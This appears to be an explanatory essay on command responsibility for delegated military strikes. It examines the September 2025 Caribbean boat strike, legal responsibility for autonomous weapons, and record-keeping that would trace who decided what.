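A superior who orders a war crime is directly responsible for it. Command responsibility, which the ICRC describes as indirect, applies to a superior who gave no such order but failed to act. Under the customary rule, as the ICRC states it, superiors are guilty if they knew, or had reason to know, that subordinates were committing or about to commit war crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures in their power to prevent them. If the crimes had already happened, superiors must take such measures to punish those responsible.

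Delegation does not end this responsibility, because a general who lets colonels approve strikes can still demand reports and take the authority back. If the general learns that a colonel has been knowingly attacking civilians, the general must stop the colonel and have the attacks investigated, even without having seen any of the strike requests. The same duty applies at much lower ranks. The ICRC uses "commander" for anyone from a strategic leader to a non-commissioned member with only a few subordinates.

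Civilian superiors can also be liable under the International Criminal Court's statute, which is quoted in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, an entry in a legal database. A civilian superior must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, whereas for a military commander it is enough that he or she should have known. The United States has not joined the court. One national law in the same entry punishes a superior who negligently fails to prevent such a crime with up to three years in prison or a fine.

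| Person | Possible ground for criminal liability | What a prosecutor must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | Committing or ordering an unlawful attack | What the approver knew and intended |
| Superior who delegated approval | Failing to prevent or punish | A subordinate's war crime, and knowledge or reason to know of it |
| Superior who set the rules | Ordering or planning unlawful attacks | That the rules themselves called for unlawful attacks |
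| Soldier who fired | Carrying out a plainly unlawful order | That the illegality was obvious |

For delegated strikes, the most important requirement of command responsibility is that a subordinate committed a war crime. If a colonel makes an honest mistake, there is no crime for the general to have prevented or punished. A general who demands 50 strikes a day from a staff that can properly check ten may cause many honest mistakes and still fall outside command responsibility. A prosecutor would have to argue that the general planned or ordered unlawful attacks, which is much harder to prove when the written orders require everyone to obey the law.

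### Whether delegation clarifies blame or moves it down

Advocates of delegation can say that it makes an identifiable person who saw the target responsible for the strike. Ray Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader in Khost, could tell his commander at once that the decision to fire had been his. When a request passes through six offices, officials in each can say they relied on the others.

Critics answer that the identifiable person is often the least powerful. The officer who had 20 seconds to review each name did not choose the software, the casualty limit or the pace. If investigators look only for whoever approved the strike, they will find that officer and may not examine the people who made those choices.

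Both claims can be true of the same strike because they concern different decisions. One person chose to attack the target, and another had already decided how much harm to accept and how long to spend checking. Low-level approval makes it easier to identify who chose the target, but not who set those limits, and it may distract from the second decision. High-level approval would not necessarily do better, since a general who approves a strike can blame the analysts as easily as he could have blamed a junior approver.

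### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they said was smuggling drugs. A second strike killed two men who had survived the first, bringing the death toll to 11. An admiral ordered the second strike, so it was not approved at a low level, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had delegated the authority to him. The aftermath can be used to test the two claims about blame.

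On 1 December the White House said that Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes, and that Bradley had ordered the second one lawfully and within his authority, according to Cebu Daily News' *US admiral ordered 2nd strike on alleged drug boat*. Bradley led the Joint Special Operations Command at the time. The next day Hegseth said that the admiral had "complete authority" and had "made the right call". Castanet's *Hegseth cites 'fog of war' in defending follow-on strike* also reports that he said he had not seen survivors and "didn't stick around" after the first strike. President Trump said that he relied on Hegseth and still did not have much information.

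The Washington Post had given a different account of where the decision came from. According to Avaz's *Američki ministar odbrane izdao naredbu*, two people with direct knowledge of the operation told the Post that Hegseth had given a spoken order, which one of them summarised as an order to kill everybody. As the smoke cleared after the first strike, commanders watching live drone video saw two men clinging to the wreck. Bradley, who was overseeing the attack from Fort Bragg in North Carolina, reportedly said on a secure conference call that the men were still legitimate targets because they might call other traffickers to collect them and their cargo. Avaz's *Novi detalji o američkom napadu na brod na Karibima* reports that CNN's sources also said the military knew about the survivors before it struck again, and that Hegseth had given an order before the operation to kill everyone on board.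 The Pentagon's spokesman called the Post's account entirely false.

Admiral Bradley briefed members of Congress behind closed doors on 4 December. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, and Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, both said afterwards that Bradley had denied receiving an order to kill everyone. Himes found the video deeply troubling, while Cotton thought it justified the strike. Bradley's denial is significant evidence in Hegseth's favour, since Bradley had an obvious interest in saying that he had followed orders, but it does not settle what Hegseth said or how others understood it.

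The White House said that the second strike was meant to destroy the boat, but the Post reported that Bradley considered the survivors themselves to be targets. The Pentagon's law of war manual cites orders to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of orders that "would be clearly illegal". If the men were helpless, an attack aimed at them was unlawful even if they had been enemy fighters an hour earlier, and anyone who knowingly carried it out could not safely rely on the defence that they were following orders.

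Legal advice does not remove the approver's responsibility either. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley consulted his command's top lawyer before ordering the second strike. This suggests he took the legal question seriously, and it could be relevant to what he believed. But the lawyer could only advise him, and the decision remained his. Hegseth has said more generally that lawyers "up and down the chain of command" approved the boat strikes. If he is right, many people reviewed them, so it is even more important to know what each was asked.

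If a court found that the second strike was a war crime, Hegseth would be directly responsible if he had ordered it. If he had not, his statement that he left after the first strike would be a good defence against the charge of failing to prevent the second, but not against the charge of failing to punish it. He said that he learned of the second strike a couple of hours later, and he has since publicly endorsed it. Even on his own account, he could therefore be liable under command responsibility, provided he knew enough about the survivors to recognise a crime.

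All of this assumes that the law of war applied. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the treaty rules on commanders' duties are less explicit for conflicts that are not between states, though customary law adds to them. The administration claims to be in such a conflict with the traffickers. Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer who advised special operations forces, told the Post that there was no legitimate war and that killing any of the men on the boats was murder. If he is right, the first strike was as unlawful as the second. The Justice Department had argued in a classified opinion that the president could authorise lethal strikes on 24 cartels and criminal groups in self-defence. The president and his advisers, not an admiral, had to decide whether to treat smugglers as military targets.

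*Total Whitewash* (Turse, August 2026) reports that the Pentagon claimed, in a new report on civilian casualties, that US forces had killed no civilians in the boat strikes. Government officials called the Pentagon's report "sickening" and a "joke". The claim depends on the disputed premise that suspected smugglers are not civilians. Even if that premise were correct, it would not excuse an attack on shipwrecked men or settle who was responsible.

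The case supports both claims about blame. Delegation made it easy to name the officer who ordered the second strike, and he had watched the target on video. It also let Hegseth praise that officer's decision while saying he himself had been elsewhere. Whether Hegseth was describing delegation accurately or escaping blame depends largely on a spoken order that the public cannot check.

### When the weapon picks the target

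Article 57 is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon because the weapon may select its target after launch. If each shot counts as a separate attack, no person decided on that attack. It makes more sense to treat the launch and the search that follows as one attack, planned and decided on by the person who activates the weapon and the commander who set its limits. Otherwise, a force could avoid its Article 57 duties by leaving the final choice to software.

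The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target. The designers may have warned that this could happen, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Critics of autonomous weapons call this the accountability gap.

*Command Responsibility* (2021), a law journal article, offers the doctrine of command responsibility as a model for defining meaningful human control. The model is a useful guide for commanders, who would have to understand the weapon, watch for signs of trouble and withdraw it if it did not work as intended. It is a poor basis for prosecution because the doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. As Corn's *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command* explains, the protocol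 also requires lawful combatants to operate under a responsible command. That requirement presupposes people who can obey or disobey. A prosecutor would usually do better to treat the drone as a weapon and ask what the people who used it knew.

Suppose a brigade releases a drone to hunt gun trucks, and the drone destroys a bus full of civilians. If the operator knew the drone often mistook buses for trucks and launched it beside a busy road anyway, the operator could be liable. If only the commander knew, the commander could be liable for choosing that road. Quéguiner notes that attackers must update their information when time has passed between the decision and the attack. A commander who lets the drone search for two hours without a new check of the road would have trouble meeting that duty.

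But if thorough tests had revealed no such problem, the road had been closed to civilians, and the bus had taken a wrong turn, probably nobody would have committed a crime. The same would be true if a careful human gunner had made an honest mistake, so this case alone does not show a gap in responsibility that is unique to machines.

A human gunner who fires at a bus without looking may be guilty of a crime or at least face punishment. If a drone makes an equally poor identification for reasons nobody foresaw, there may be no person whose conduct was equally bad. This leaves a gap in responsibility, though a narrower one than Sparrow's argument suggests. The gap widens if governments field weapons whose failures they haven't studied, because people can then more easily plead ignorance. The officials who must approve new autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 could narrow it by listing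 the failures they know about and making sure operators read the list. The state should remain responsible for an unlawful attack and owe compensation for it, even when no individual is guilty.

### Records that would trace responsibility

Records kept to measure delay and errors could also help trace responsibility if they named the approver and the order that gave that person authority. They should preserve what was on the approver's screen, because a database may hold a warning that the approver never saw. This would also protect junior officers, who could prove, for example, that the screen had labelled a school as a factory.

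A single 20-second approval may have a good explanation, such as a file the officer had studied the day before. If everyone in a strike cell takes 20 seconds, the likely cause is the workload, and investigators should question whoever set it. They can do so only if the force also keeps the orders that set the casualty limits, the number of strikes expected each day and the number of staff, with the name of the person who signed each one. Without those orders, investigators will have detailed records of what captains did but almost none of what generals decided.

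Senior officials can avoid such a record by giving orders aloud, so someone should log spoken orders as they are given and read them back to the person who gave them. In the boat strike, such a log could have settled whether Hegseth ordered the military to kill everyone. Someone outside the unit should hold a copy of each record, since a unit accused of wrongdoing has a reason to lose or rewrite its own. The records can stay secret from the public as long as investigators can get them.

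For an autonomous weapon, the force would also need a record of the limits its commander set, the software version, and what the sensors detected before the weapon fired. The sensor data may be impossible to recover from a drone that explodes on its target while an enemy jams its link. Investigators would then have only the launch record, so the person who activates such a drone should be able to justify the whole attack from what was known at launch.
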